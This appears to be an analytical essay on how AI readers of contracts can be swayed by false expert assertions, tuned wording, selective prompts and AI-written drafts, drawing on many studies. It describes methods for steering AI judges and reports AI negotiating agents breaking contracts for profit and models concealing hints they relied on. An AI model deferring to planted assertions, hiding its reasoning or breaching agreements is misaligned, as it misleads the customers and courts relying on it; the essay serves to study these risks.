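*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) examines which features of a misleading sentence matter most. The researchers used AI judges to decide whether another AI system had completed a computer task, such as moving 200 records into a new database. The judges could open the database and count the records. The researchers then added one false sentence stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently found that it failed, or that it succeeded if the judge had originally failed it. This overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

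In 67–75% of their harmful reversals, the two judges from Anthropic's Claude family investigated properly, reached the correct conclusion in their own words, and then deferred to the expert. They were also more likely to defer in runs where they investigated longer. So an AI reader that quotes the liability limit correctly may still accept the vendor's claim that the limit is ordinary.

Brown and colleagues varied the sentence in a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the judge had to list the errors in a failed attempt. Stating that an error was present had much more effect than telling the judge to check for it. Confident wording worked better than hedged wording, and an expert's opinion worked better than another AI judge's. Naming a source without asserting anything had about the same effect as neutral filler. If the same holds for contracts, a recital that experienced lawyers consider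 the terms balanced would have more effect than one that only mentions their involvement.

This comparison does not show that framing cues work better than review directives. Brown and colleagues instructed the judge only to look for an error, whereas a review directive specifies what the AI reader should report. They did not compare an assertion with a command to reach a particular conclusion.

Two of the paper's other results suggest the effect would be smaller in contracts. The false sentence worked best in the operator's instructions or at the end of the user's message, and had roughly half as much effect inside the material under review, where a contract's wording would be. On four of the five datasets, it also persuaded the judges to condemn good work more often than to approve bad work, whereas a drafter nearly always wants approval. Still, even a hedged remark from someone who admitted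 to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

The assertion doesn't have to be a deliberate lie. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to check whether an answer cited an internet standard that a later one had replaced. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. In some runs they also saw a line from an incomplete amendment record, which wrongly listed the old standard as in force. These are the numbers of outdated citations each model caught, out of 24:

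| Model | Documents only | With the mistaken line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The models also caught fewer errors when the line contained only the true statement that no replacement was on record. A drafter could similarly use a true but uninformative statement, such as a recital that the customer did not object to the clause during negotiations.

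A statement's effect on how a model reads a contract may depend on how much the model trusts its source. When Shah and colleagues labelled the same line as an unverified note from an automated tool, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude again caught most of what the line had made them miss. A recital comes from an interested party, so a careful reader should give it no more weight than an unverified note. But it appears in a formal agreement that both sides are about to adopt, and nobody has measured whether models treat it as one side's claim or as an established fact.

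### Popularity, length and position

An appeal to majority opinion seems to sway an AI less than an appeal to authority. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to incorrect solutions to maths problems and asked 14 models to grade them from 0 to 5. They analysed seven kinds of persuasion in detail, each across 24 combinations of four models and six sets of problems. A claim of majority support, the closest match to a remark about market practice, raised the average score in 11 of the 24 combinations. An appeal to expert authority raised it in 18, and an appeal to the grader's own earlier judgments raised it in 22.

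The increases were small. The appeal to earlier judgments added 3.55% on average in the combinations where it worked, and majority support added 1.41%. One of the largest increases, 8%, moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's average from 3.88 to 4.19. These are old models, and an arithmetic mistake is wrong regardless of the surrounding text. Framing might have more effect on a question without a fixed answer, such as whether a liability limit is reasonable.

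The evidence on length and position comes mostly from models comparing two answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists known biases of AI judges, including preferences for longer answers and for answers in certain positions in the input. A contract reviewer usually sees only one version of a clause, so neither bias transfers directly. Length could matter when a company's tool compares the vendor's wording with the company's standard clause, since the longer version may look more careful.

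Models tend to use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at the beginning or end. A drafter could exploit this in a long contract by describing the deal favourably in the opening recitals and placing a harsh limit somewhere in the middle. Many ordinary contracts already have this layout, so the layout alone is not evidence of bad intent.

### Why close cases matter most

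In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues (2024) added a plausible but fake reference to the weaker of two answers and recorded how often an AI judge switched its preference to that answer. Nogacki reports that GPT-4 switched in 4–9% of cases when the answers clearly differed in quality. When the answers were close, GPT-4 switched in 40% of cases and Claude 3 Opus in 55%.

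A judge choosing at random would have switched 37% of the time across the whole study. If the chance rate for close pairs is roughly the same, much of GPT-4's 40% could come from having no firm preference to begin with. Claude 3 Opus's 55% is harder to explain that way. Overall switching rates were 66% for GPT-4 and 70% for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4's overall rate exceeds its rate for either clear or close pairs, so the two sets of numbers must come from different comparisons and shouldn't be combined.

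There is also a simple mathematical reason to expect close cases to be the most sensitive. Suppose an AI reader flags a clause as risky with probability *p*, and a framing cue lowers the log-odds of a flag by a fixed amount *d*:

ln(*p′* / (1 − *p′*)) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − *d*,

where *p′* is the probability after the drafter adds the cue. With *d* = 1, a clause that the model would flag half the time now gets a flag 27% of the time. A clause that it would flag 99% of the time still gets one 97% of the time. The same cue removes 23 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second. The value of *d* here is only an illustration, since no one has estimated it for contracts.

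A remark about market practice is unlikely to get an outrageous clause past an AI reader. But the vendor writes both the clause and the remark, so it can set a liability limit slightly too low, or define recoverable losses slightly too narrowly, and use the remark to tip the AI's assessment. Nogacki considers such borderline provisions the most dangerous. Each may cost the customer only a little, but a standard form can contain several of them and reach thousands of customers.

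In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how far an advocate's quality affects an AI judge's decision. They had stronger and weaker AI advocates argue each side of 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, and they chose hard questions because persuasion matters most there. Courts also see many close cases, because parties tend to settle disputes with an obvious outcome. Suttle and Lillis note that a good judge should respond to a better argument but shouldn't simply follow the better advocate. Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, that the arguments presented to the models substantially shaped their legal conclusions.

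In that experiment, each side had an advocate, but when a customer uploads a vendor's contract for review, the file presents only the vendor's side. The customer's tool has to generate the opposing argument itself, and it may not do so if it accepts the vendor's description of the clause.

### From verdicts and grades to contracts

In most of the experiments, the model gives an overall judgment, such as a verdict, a grade or a choice between two answers. Some contract review also calls for a judgment, as when a customer asks whether an agreement is fair or a clause is standard. Much of it involves finding a specific fact, such as the amount of the liability limit. A remark about market practice has no bearing on what that amount is, so framing cues should affect judgments more than factual answers. A company that compares each clause with its own written policy also has a standard that the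 drafter did not supply.

In contracts, unlike in grading, wording that changes a model's reading may be legally relevant. In some legal systems, a recital that the parties are experienced businesses may affect whether a court will enforce a harsh term, so a model that changes its view of enforceability because of a true recital may be reading the contract correctly. It makes a mistake if it accepts the recital when one party is a sole trader with no lawyer, or if it treats the parties' experience as evidence that a clause is common. An experiment that counted every change as manipulation would not separate correct changes from mistakes.

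The nearest large test on contracts measures a different weakness, which is failing to notice flaws. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used AI to introduce flaws into existing agreements, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. The flaws were of five kinds: ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terminology, broken structure and contradiction. Each kind had two versions, one that conflicted with another part of the contract and one that conflicted with the law. Among the documents based on commercial contracts, GPT-4o mini caught roughly half of the flawed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more than 90%, but only about half of the documents it flagged had a flaw. A customer who gets that many false alarms may soon start to ignore them.

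None of those flaws was a framing cue, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well such cues work. It does show that a drafter may get a bad clause past some models without any special wording. Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested smaller and older models than the best now available. AI wrote the flaws, although human reviewers checked a quarter of the dataset.

In tests by Devadiga and Lakshman (2026), which Nogacki also reports, models answered 180 items, a mix of bar-exam-style questions and contract clauses. When they then faced rhetorical pressure with no legal basis, they abandoned correct answers 62.1% of the time. Nogacki treats this as evidence that models defer to the user, and infers that they may defer in the same way to a document's author. But a customer who pastes in a vendor's contract hasn't endorsed what it says, and a well-trained model should distinguish the vendor's claims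 from the customer's.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Wanjura and colleagues found that they resist crude demands for a better grade in student essays much more than older models do. But the false expert review worked on Claude Opus 4.7, the mistaken amendment record misled GPT-5.5, and more reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 slightly more sensitive to framing. One explanation is that developers have trained models to resist commands found in documents, while a factual claim in a document is usually something the user wants considered. Greater size didn't help either in Molfetta and colleagues' study, where the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model did no better with altered documents than the 20-billion-parameter version.

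Chun and Elkins (2026) found in *The Paradox of Robustness* that models making rule-based decisions in healthcare, law and finance were almost completely unaffected by emotional framing. This result is much more reassuring than those of the other studies, but it needn't contradict them. A sad story gives a model no information about whether someone meets a rule, while an expert's opinion or a claim about market practice appears to bear on the answer. Drafters would also have little use for emotional appeals, which would look out of place in a software agreement. The contrast suggests that cues presented as relevant facts are the ones to worry about.

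### Human readers are swayed too

Irrelevant numbers and the framing of a problem can also sway human judges, as Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich found when they tested 167 federal magistrate judges about 25 years ago. Models may be less susceptible to some biases. Posner and Saran found that sympathy for a defendant influenced GPT-4o less than it influenced real judges, according to the Law Society of Ireland. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, fake references swayed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus much more often than they swayed the human participants, who switched their choices 37% of the time, the same rate as random choice. GPT-4o switched slightly less often than the humans did.

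A model's susceptibility to framing needs to be compared with that of the person who would otherwise read the contract. For many consumers, nobody would read it, and a somewhat biased AI reader may give them a better warning than not reading the terms at all.

A drafter can query an AI model thousands of times in advance, which isn't possible with a human reader. In Hwang and colleagues' maths tests, the claim of majority support failed more often than it worked. But a drafter who tests each cue on the model first would keep only the ones that work on a particular clause, so the average effect in an experiment may understate what such a drafter can achieve.

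Courts also have procedures that limit the effect of framing on human judges. The other side can challenge a misleading description, and a judge usually has to give reasons that a higher court can review. A customer checking a contract before signing has neither protection. Having a lawyer review the AI's summary helps, but if she reads the vendor's phrase "market-standard liability limit" before the clause itself, she may be less inclined to question that description.

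## What can a drafter gain by testing wording on the model, and what if the drafter is an AI?

A drafter can try versions of a clause on the model the signatories probably use, keep the one that gets the most favourable answer, then vary it and test again. The drafter does not need to know why any wording works. No published experiment seems to have tested this method on contracts, so any estimate of the gain has to start from assumed numbers.

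### The best of twenty

Suppose a software contract leaves it unclear whether the vendor's liability limit covers a data breach. The vendor wants the answer to be yes, and the AI reader gives that answer with probability 0.55. The vendor's lawyer now writes twenty versions of the clause. The probability of a "yes" differs between versions, following a bell curve centred on 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so about two-thirds of the versions fall between 0.45 and 0.65. On average, the highest of twenty values from a bell curve lies 1.87 standard deviations above the centre:

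0.55 + 1.87 × 0.10 ≈ 0.74.

The vendor's chance of getting its preferred reading has risen from slightly over 50% to about 75%, although the deal has not changed. Testing five versions would have brought it to about 67% and testing a hundred to about 80%, so much of the gain comes from the first few versions.

The 0.74 figure holds only if the vendor knows each version's probability exactly. The vendor has to estimate these probabilities by asking the model repeatedly, and the best-scoring version will owe part of its score to luck. If the vendor asks ten times about each version, the true probability of the best-scoring one will average only about 0.65. With a hundred questions per version, or 2,000 in all, it will average about 0.72.

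The result depends most on the assumed spread of 0.10. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much that spread could vary. It reanalyses figures from the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who put five questions from hard-fought appeals to models in 2,000 phrasings each. GPT-4.1's verdict changed in at most 3% of the phrasings for two questions, in 2–9% for another, and in between 28% and 52% for the remaining two. Choi varied the prompt, whereas a drafter controls only the contract, so the numbers don't transfer directly, but they suggest that rewording gains very little on some questions and a great deal on others, even among disputes hard enough to reach an appeal court.

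### Asking three models

The customer could put the question to three models and go with the majority. If each model favours the vendor with probability *p*, and their answers to a given wording are independent of each other, the majority favours the vendor with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

At *p* = 0.55 this gives 0.57. Suppose the vendor's tuning sways only one of the three models. If that model supports the vendor, the vendor needs at least one of the other two, which has probability 0.80. If it doesn't, the vendor needs both, which has probability 0.30. The vendor's overall chance of a majority is therefore 0.74 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.30 ≈ 0.67.

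| Wording | One reader | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Tuned, sways one of the three | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Tuned, sways all three | 0.74 | 0.83 |

If the tuning works on only one of the three models, the panel cuts the vendor's gain from 19 percentage points to 10. If it works on all three, the panel increases the gain to 26 points, so the customer would have done better to ask one model. A majority vote cancels out mistakes the models make separately but amplifies any bias they share.

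Even a panel of three models may not be enough if the vendor knows which models are on it. Suppose the three models react to wording in unrelated ways, each with the same spread of 0.10. A vendor that tests its twenty versions on all three and keeps the one with the best majority result still reaches about 0.73. The customer would need at least one reader that the vendor couldn't test in advance.

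### An answer key for contracts

To find out whether models make the same mistakes, researchers need to know the right answers, and Grimmelmann and colleagues objected that contract interpretation has none. Arbel and Hoffman created some by taking signed contracts, hiding a clause that the parties had agreed to, and describing a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers then predicted the outcome from the rest of the contract, and the hidden clause provided the correct answer.

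They began with three contracts from court filings behind a paywall, which models were less likely to have seen in training. One was a booking agreement for a rapper's European tour. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if a show didn't take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was the cause. Readers learned that the artist had cancelled after a fall, then chose from four answers, in random order, about whether the agency still got its commission. The other contracts involved a law firm's fee after its client settled without telling the firm, and surplus bottles that a manufacturer made because a tea company had forecast extra demand.

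The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models, each run 20 times. Guessing would score 25%. The public scored 55%, the lawyers and judges 59%, and the models 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 answered everything correctly, while GLM 5.1, the weakest model, scored 70%. A follow-up question covered the finer details of the hidden clause, such as when the agency would lose its commission. The models got both questions right 54% of the time, and the human readers about 26%.

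The hidden clauses had sometimes left traces elsewhere in the agreements. For example, a visible section of the tour agreement also stated that a cancellation does not affect the agency's right to commission. A term the parties never wrote down may leave fewer clues, and Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to natural gaps.

### The contract or the usual deal?

A model could also score well just by knowing what such contracts usually contain. To check this, Arbel and Hoffman asked the models the same questions but gave them only the title of each contract. Accuracy fell from 88% to 68% overall. It did not fall for the law firm's fee or the bottles, but it dropped to barely above chance for the tour agreement. The text evidently helped the models only where the deal was unusual.

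They then had the contracts rewritten to favour the other side and kept the same questions and answer options. The models' accuracy was 60%. They conclude that the predictions changed with the edited terms, but not by enough, and they call the models "excessively obstinate". They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and a third from the wording of the particular contract.

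Another worry was that models are just good at multiple-choice tests. Arbel and Hoffman therefore collected 145 recent agreements from US securities filings and asked a yes-or-no question about who should win each dispute. In an initial set of 60, the models were right 76% of the time when given only the description of the dispute, and 82% when also given the contract. For disputes that the other models had mostly got wrong without the contract, adding it raised accuracy from 26% to 49%.

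They take this as evidence that the models were using the text, but the support is fairly weak. A coin toss would also get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so reading the contract corrected a misleading expectation but did not reliably lead the models to the right answer. Arbel and Hoffman also chose the hard disputes after seeing the results, and when they tried to identify hard disputes in advance, they found no reliable gain overall.

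A further test on 119 commercial contracts, most filed in 2026, is more convincing. The six models picked the right answer 87% of the time overall, 94% when the hidden clause followed the normal market or legal rule, and 60% when it reversed that rule. An AI model sorted the clauses into these two groups, so the split is approximate.

The models in this test also tended to fail together, which affects the panel calculation. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always fail on the same contracts. All six models missed the same five contracts, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. If each model had failed independently 13% of the time, the chance of all six missing even one contract would have been less than one in a thousand. Part of the overlap occurs because some contracts are harder than others, but a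 customer relying on a panel still gets the wrong answer when the models fail together.

Arbel and Hoffman conclude that a panel lets the parties replicate and contest a reading but adds little independent verification. The correlation doesn't show how often wording that sways one model would sway the others, because nobody had tuned these contracts to sway a model. But the correlation does make it harder to dismiss the 0.83 in the table as a worst case.

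### Why a good reader is easier to steer

Arbel and Hoffman explain the models' success by the way people make contracts. The price reflects who bears which risks, and those risks affect the rules on termination and excuse, so each clause carries information about the others. Information theory calls this mutual information. If *T* is the hidden term and *C* is the rest of the contract, it is

I(*T*; *C*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *C*),

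where H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the term before reading the contract and H(*T* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

A reader that ignored *C* would be immune to tuning, but in the three-contract test it would also have lost 20 percentage points of accuracy. In an ordinary contract, the visible clauses are good evidence of an unstated term because they come from the same bargain. A drafter who edits those clauses only to change the reader's estimate breaks that connection, but the reader may still rely on it.

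A vendor that lowers its price to make a deal look balanced gives up money, but it can change a heading, add a recital or reorder the paragraphs for free. Drafters are therefore likely to tune mostly the parts they can change for free, and an AI reader should give those parts less weight. Arbel and Hoffman reversed the direction of whole agreements, so their results don't show how far a few free edits would move a model.

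After the main question about the bottles, Arbel and Hoffman asked the models what price the manufacturer could charge. The models got the price wrong in all 84 runs in which they had answered the main question correctly. In 81 of those runs, they chose the price listed in section 1, although the hidden clause allowed the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage. Arbel and Hoffman suspect that the conspicuous numbers in section 1 distracted the models. A drafter who ran such a test on its own form might learn where to put a number that it wanted the model to use.

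### How drafting would adapt

Arbel and Hoffman expect that if courts begin to accept a model's reading as evidence, parties will run contracts through the model before signing, especially when the contract names the model. Both sides would then see how the model fills each gap in the contract, and accidental gaps would become rare.

The remaining gaps would have one of two explanations. Either both parties saw the prediction and were happy with it, which Arbel and Hoffman call endorsement, or one of them disliked it but kept quiet to avoid reopening the negotiations, which they call strategy. To tell which it was, they would let a court look at the drafting records, including records of which models each side used, what those models predicted and whether anyone had raised the issue.

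This works best for two companies with similar resources. If only the drafter runs the model, it can adjust what it leaves out as well as what it writes. Suppose the vendor's contract doesn't mention who pays to export the customer's data when the subscription ends. The vendor has found that the model likely to interpret the contract will infer that the customer pays. An express charge might put the customer off, and her review tool would probably flag it, so the vendor is better off saying nothing. The customer never saw the model's prediction, so she neither endorsed it nor made a strategic choice to accept it.

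The masking results suggest a limit to this tactic. Models tend to fill a gap with the usual term, so leaving a term out helps the vendor most when the usual term already favors the vendor. To get an unusual charge read into the contract, the vendor would also have to adjust the surrounding text. Even that might not be enough, because the models tended to keep the usual term when the whole agreement supported a different one.

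### When an AI writes the contract

Suppose the drafter is an AI system more capable than the customers' AI assistants, and the company instructs it to write terms that those assistants will describe favourably. The system can try thousands of versions, changing many clauses at once, and keep the one whose combined changes have the most favourable effect. The chosen draft might differ from an ordinary one only in the order of two conditions, a choice between synonyms and where a definition appears. A lawyer comparing the two drafts could find both acceptable.

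A human drafter who adds a remark about market practice knows why it's there, and a suspicious reader can guess. The AI's draft may contain no deceptive phrase, because the search kept each wording only for its effect on the model. Even the people who run the system may be unable to explain why the wording works. If no sentence looks suspicious, the customer can't use the simple check of removing one and asking the model again.

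This scenario is still an argument, but experiments support parts of it. Arbel and Hoffman cite Sclar and colleagues, who found that formatting changes with no effect on meaning could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. They also cite a 2025 study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint to reach an answer mentioned it less than 20% of the time in most settings. Asking the AI reader to explain its conclusion may therefore not reveal which wording influenced it.

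AI systems have so far been unimpressive at making contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents negotiate a catering supply contract and carry it out over several simulated weeks. The agents did well when conditions were predictable, but in one environment with very uncertain prices and deliveries, only three of nine pairings agreed on a contract that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. The agents also rarely added terms for unexpected events unless prompted.

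But tuning doesn't require that kind of foresight. The drafter needs only a way to score each version and the patience to test many of them. In the same experiment, the agents also broke their contracts for extra profit in 16–90% of episodes, even when their partners were keeping to the terms. Direct instructions or institutional incentives against this reduced the rate to 2.8–13.1%. If drafting agents behave similarly, how they draft will depend heavily on whether the company asks for fair terms or only for terms that get a favourable summary.

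Arbel and Hoffman see a deeper problem with contracts that AI agents write. Their method works because the visible clauses come from a human bargain, and an AI's text may have no such bargain behind it. If it doesn't, a model's 88% accuracy on human contracts doesn't show how well it can recover what anyone intended. They suggest that the parties' instructions to their agents might become the best evidence of intent. If an AI had tuned the contract, those instructions could also be the only written record of the purpose.

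### Do models prefer machine-written text?

An AI drafter might have an advantage before it does any tuning. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, paired human-written product advertisements, paper abstracts and film summaries with versions that language models had written. Other language models and a small group of people then chose between them. These are the percentages of choices that went to the version by GPT-4:

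| Text | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertisements | 36 | 89 |
| Paper abstracts | 61 | 78 |
| Film summaries | 58 | 70 |

Better writing doesn't easily explain the gap for advertisements, because the human raters mostly preferred the human-written versions. But there were only 13 human raters in total, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the choices were between two sales pitches or two summaries, not contracts.

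If each model favoured only its own style, the customer could protect herself by using a different company's model from the vendor's. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to test this. After accounting for how attractive each model's text was overall and how much each model favoured machine-written text, he found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often, with a range of −0.8 to 4.6, so the true figure could be zero. All five models favoured GPT-4's advertisements. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has an interest in the answer, but he used the original study's public counts, and others can check his figures.

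Shared preferences weaken a panel, because text that appeals to one member will tend to appeal to the others. Żatuchin also cites research on web content in which 79–84% of the inferred preference rules were common to Gemini, GPT and Claude. Those rules concern which content search engines tend to use, and it is unknown whether a similar overlap exists for contract wording.

### Drafters and readers from the same family

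Other research has found that models do favour their own text. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models rewrite 2,245 human-written résumés and then judge them. Most of the models strongly preferred their own versions to the originals, even after controlling for quality. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Results were less consistent when models compared their own résumés with those written by other models. DeepSeek-V3 clearly favoured its own, while GPT-4o showed no steady pattern.

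Two of the studies that Żatuchin reviews found that models rated text from their own family about 3 to 12 percentage points higher, even after excluding each model's judgments of its own text. The evidence is mixed, though. In a comparison of 20 AI judges on answers of equal quality, eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

Using a related model could help a drafter even if the reader has no such preference. If a vendor's drafting system and the customer's assistant share an underlying model, the vendor can test its wording on something very close to the actual reader, without needing access to the customer's product and without the company that makes it seeing the queries.

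The closest evidence from legal writing comes from a Polish qualifying exam for members of the board that hears public procurement appeals. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o gave language models' exam answers high marks for legal reasoning and largely missed weaknesses that the human examiners identified. There were no human-written answers for comparison, so GPT-4o may have been lenient towards all answers, not just machine-written ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a paper on medicine, cites earlier findings that length, style and familiar wording contribute to a preference for machine-written text. An AI drafter could easily supply these features.

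There is also evidence against a strong effect. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested 11 kinds of bias and found that the best AI judges generally scored biased answers lower than clean ones. Another study in Żatuchin's review found that models preferred their own text when the task was about style, but not when they had to answer factual questions from retrieved documents. Polished machine prose, like framing cues, is therefore more likely to affect a judgment, such as which of two drafts is better, than a factual answer.

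Negotiators often choose between drafts. A small business owner might write her own amendment to a clause and ask an assistant to compare it with the vendor's AI-written version. If the preference for machine-written text carries over to contracts, her version starts at a disadvantage unrelated to its terms. She could have an AI polish her amendment first, or tell the assistant to ignore who wrote each version. With résumés, Xu and colleagues reduced the preference by 17–63% using an instruction of that kind, or a majority vote that included smaller models less able to recognise their own text. The vote worked because the smaller models shared less of the main model's bias.

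## What does a party gain by choosing the model, the prompt or the forum?

A party can choose the model, the prompt or the forum either when it writes the contract or after a dispute begins.

Suppose a vendor and a customer disagree about whether a liability limit covers a data breach. Once the dispute has begun, the vendor's lawyer knows exactly what is at stake and can try several models and questions, then show the court the answer that most favors the vendor. The customer's lawyer can do the same. If the vendor had instead fixed the model, the question or the forum in its standard form years earlier, it would have had to guess which disputes would arise, but the customer would have had no say in the choice.

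### Nine ways to ask one question

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, measured how much the form of a question affects a model's answer. They used 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a GPS unit damaged in a collision counts as a car "accessory", and asked 15 models about each one in nine ways that all called for the same judgment. One version asked whether the policy covered the loss, "yes or no", and another reversed the order to "no or yes". Others asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or offered two lettered options.

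In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the nine versions of the question did not all produce the same result. This overstates the models' inconsistency, because one odd answer in nine was enough to count, and some versions would confuse a person too, such as one asking whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was not covered. GPT-4 reached the same result on at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four most troublesome versions, the other five all agreed only a third of the time.

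A litigant needs only one wording of the prompt that produces a favourable answer. Asking Llama 70B whether it agreed that the policyholder was not covered, instead of whether it agreed that she was, changed the share of disputes it decided in the policyholder's favour by more than 40 percentage points. Either question would look reasonable in a lawyer's brief. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone keeps changing the prompt until the model gives the desired answer.

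The choice of model mattered even more in the extreme cases. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, one small Llama model found no cover in any of the 138 disputes, and two even smaller ones found cover in all of them. Nobody would recommend these models to a court, but an insurer that could name any model in its policy would have reason to choose the one that never found cover.

Earlier researchers had put the same disputes to more than 1,300 English speakers. GPT-4's answers to the plain question came closest to theirs, accounting for about 60% of the variation in how many people thought each loss was covered. It could predict the majority view 83% of the time, but only with a cut-off chosen using the human answers. Always guessing "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one dispute, an artist's bathtub cracked after she filled it with paint, and the paint damaged her walls.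 GPT-4 strongly favoured cover under a clause for "escape of water", but only 17% of the people thought the loss was covered.

The models were mostly small or old, and Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose ones with little training beyond the basic stages. They also read the answer from the model's first word, which gave it no chance to reason. The results are a warning against using such models carelessly, but they are a poor guide to how often a current model would change its answer.

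### The half-finished sentence, the names and the dice

Grimmelmann and colleagues found that one model could support both sides of the Famiglio divorce, where millions of dollars depended on whether the first or second petition counted. They compared the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to the words "first" and "second" in its answer. "First" was twice as likely as "second" if the answer began "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" if it began "the date of the ___ filing". A lawyer could report either number alone and truthfully call it the model's estimate.

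GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less sensitive to the order of the options, but swapping the spouses' names reduced how often they gave an equivocal answer from about 80% to 50%.

A party may not need to change the prompt to get a different answer. Grimmelmann and colleagues put Judge Newsom's two questions about landscaping to ChatGPT again, and this time it answered that installing a trampoline was not typically landscaping. Chatbots generate some of their words at random, and the wording of ChatGPT's first answer, a definition of landscaping, affected its second. If the definition ended its list of examples with "other features", the model was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it. Newsom ran each query ten times in his next opinion on the subject. Repeating a query is a good way to deal with randomness, provided that the person asking reports every answer.

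A party can also choose how to extract an answer from the model. Choi, whose paper calls off-the-shelf models "unreliable judges", sometimes measured word probabilities and sometimes asked the model how confident it was. Arbel and Hoffman calculate from his figures that the verdict on one question changed in at least 28% of phrasings when he measured probabilities, and in at most 3.5% when he asked for the model's confidence. They reasonably see this as grounds for caution about Choi's results, but it also means a litigant can choose between two defensible methods.

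Arbel and Hoffman respond to the broader criticism by comparing models with people. When Choi asked questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich, GPT-4.1's answers differed from the average human answer by 19.7 percentage points, while a typical person's differed by 21 to 23. So a model may be no less reliable than a randomly chosen reader, but a litigant doesn't choose at random. Parties already shop for expert witnesses, who charge fees and face cross-examination, but trying another prompt costs a few cents and the other side may never hear of it.

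Newer models can also be sensitive to the wording of a question about a contract. When Arbel and Hoffman tested models on 145 recent agreements, they asked in separate sessions whether one party should win and whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time; otherwise, the result depended on which party the question named.

### Ten prompts and one reported answer

If one reasonable prompt in five produces the answer the vendor wants, and the answers are independent, the chance that none of ten prompts produces it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A vendor who tries ten prompts therefore has an 89% chance of getting at least one favourable answer to show the court. The table gives the same calculation for questions on which a smaller or larger share of prompts produces the favourable answer.

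| Chance that one prompt favours the vendor | At least one of three | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | 26% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 40% | 78% | 99% |

Real answers are unlikely to be fully independent. If the model would give the same answer to every prompt about a dispute, the vendor's chance stays at 20% even after trying ten prompts. Ten prompts that differ only in their synonyms may be nearly identical tests. A vendor that also changes the model, the order of the options and whether the question contains a "not" should get closer to 89%.

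Selective reporting also makes the answer almost useless as evidence. Suppose a prompt produces an answer favouring the vendor 80% of the time when the vendor's reading is correct and 20% of the time when it is wrong. An undecided judge who sees a favourable answer from one honest query should become 80% confident in the vendor's reading. If the vendor tried ten prompts and reported a favourable answer, the judge would see such an answer almost 100% of the time when the vendor is right and 89% of the time when it is wrong. Her confidence should rise only from 50% to about 53%. But if she doesn't know about the other nine prompts, she will treat the answer as the result of one honest query.

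The customer has the same contract, so she can run competing prompts. If both sides do this, the judge may see each side submit an answer that favors it and learn very little. If only the vendor has the money or knowledge to do it, the judge sees a one-sided result that looks like a neutral measurement.

### Steadier models make the choice of model matter more

Some recent evidence suggests that the strongest models' answers are harder to change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked ten systems to label statements about non-disclosure agreements as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. For each of 30 agreements, they picked one statement and requested its label in four ways: on its own, with 16 other statements visible, as the first of 17 statements to label, and as the last of 17. They made each request three times.

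OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 4 of 90 labels when the other statements became visible, 3 when it had to label them all, and 3 when the order changed. It gave the same label all twelve times for 28 of the 30 statements. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 14 of 90 labels when the order changed, and 12 of those changes were from right to wrong.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that prompt shopping would fail with GPT-6 Astra. Zhang and colleagues never reworded or negated the statements, and they didn't search for a prompt that would produce a particular label. The agreements also came with reference answers, unlike the disputes that reach an appeal court. Two unstable statements out of only 30 is statistically compatible with a true instability rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%.

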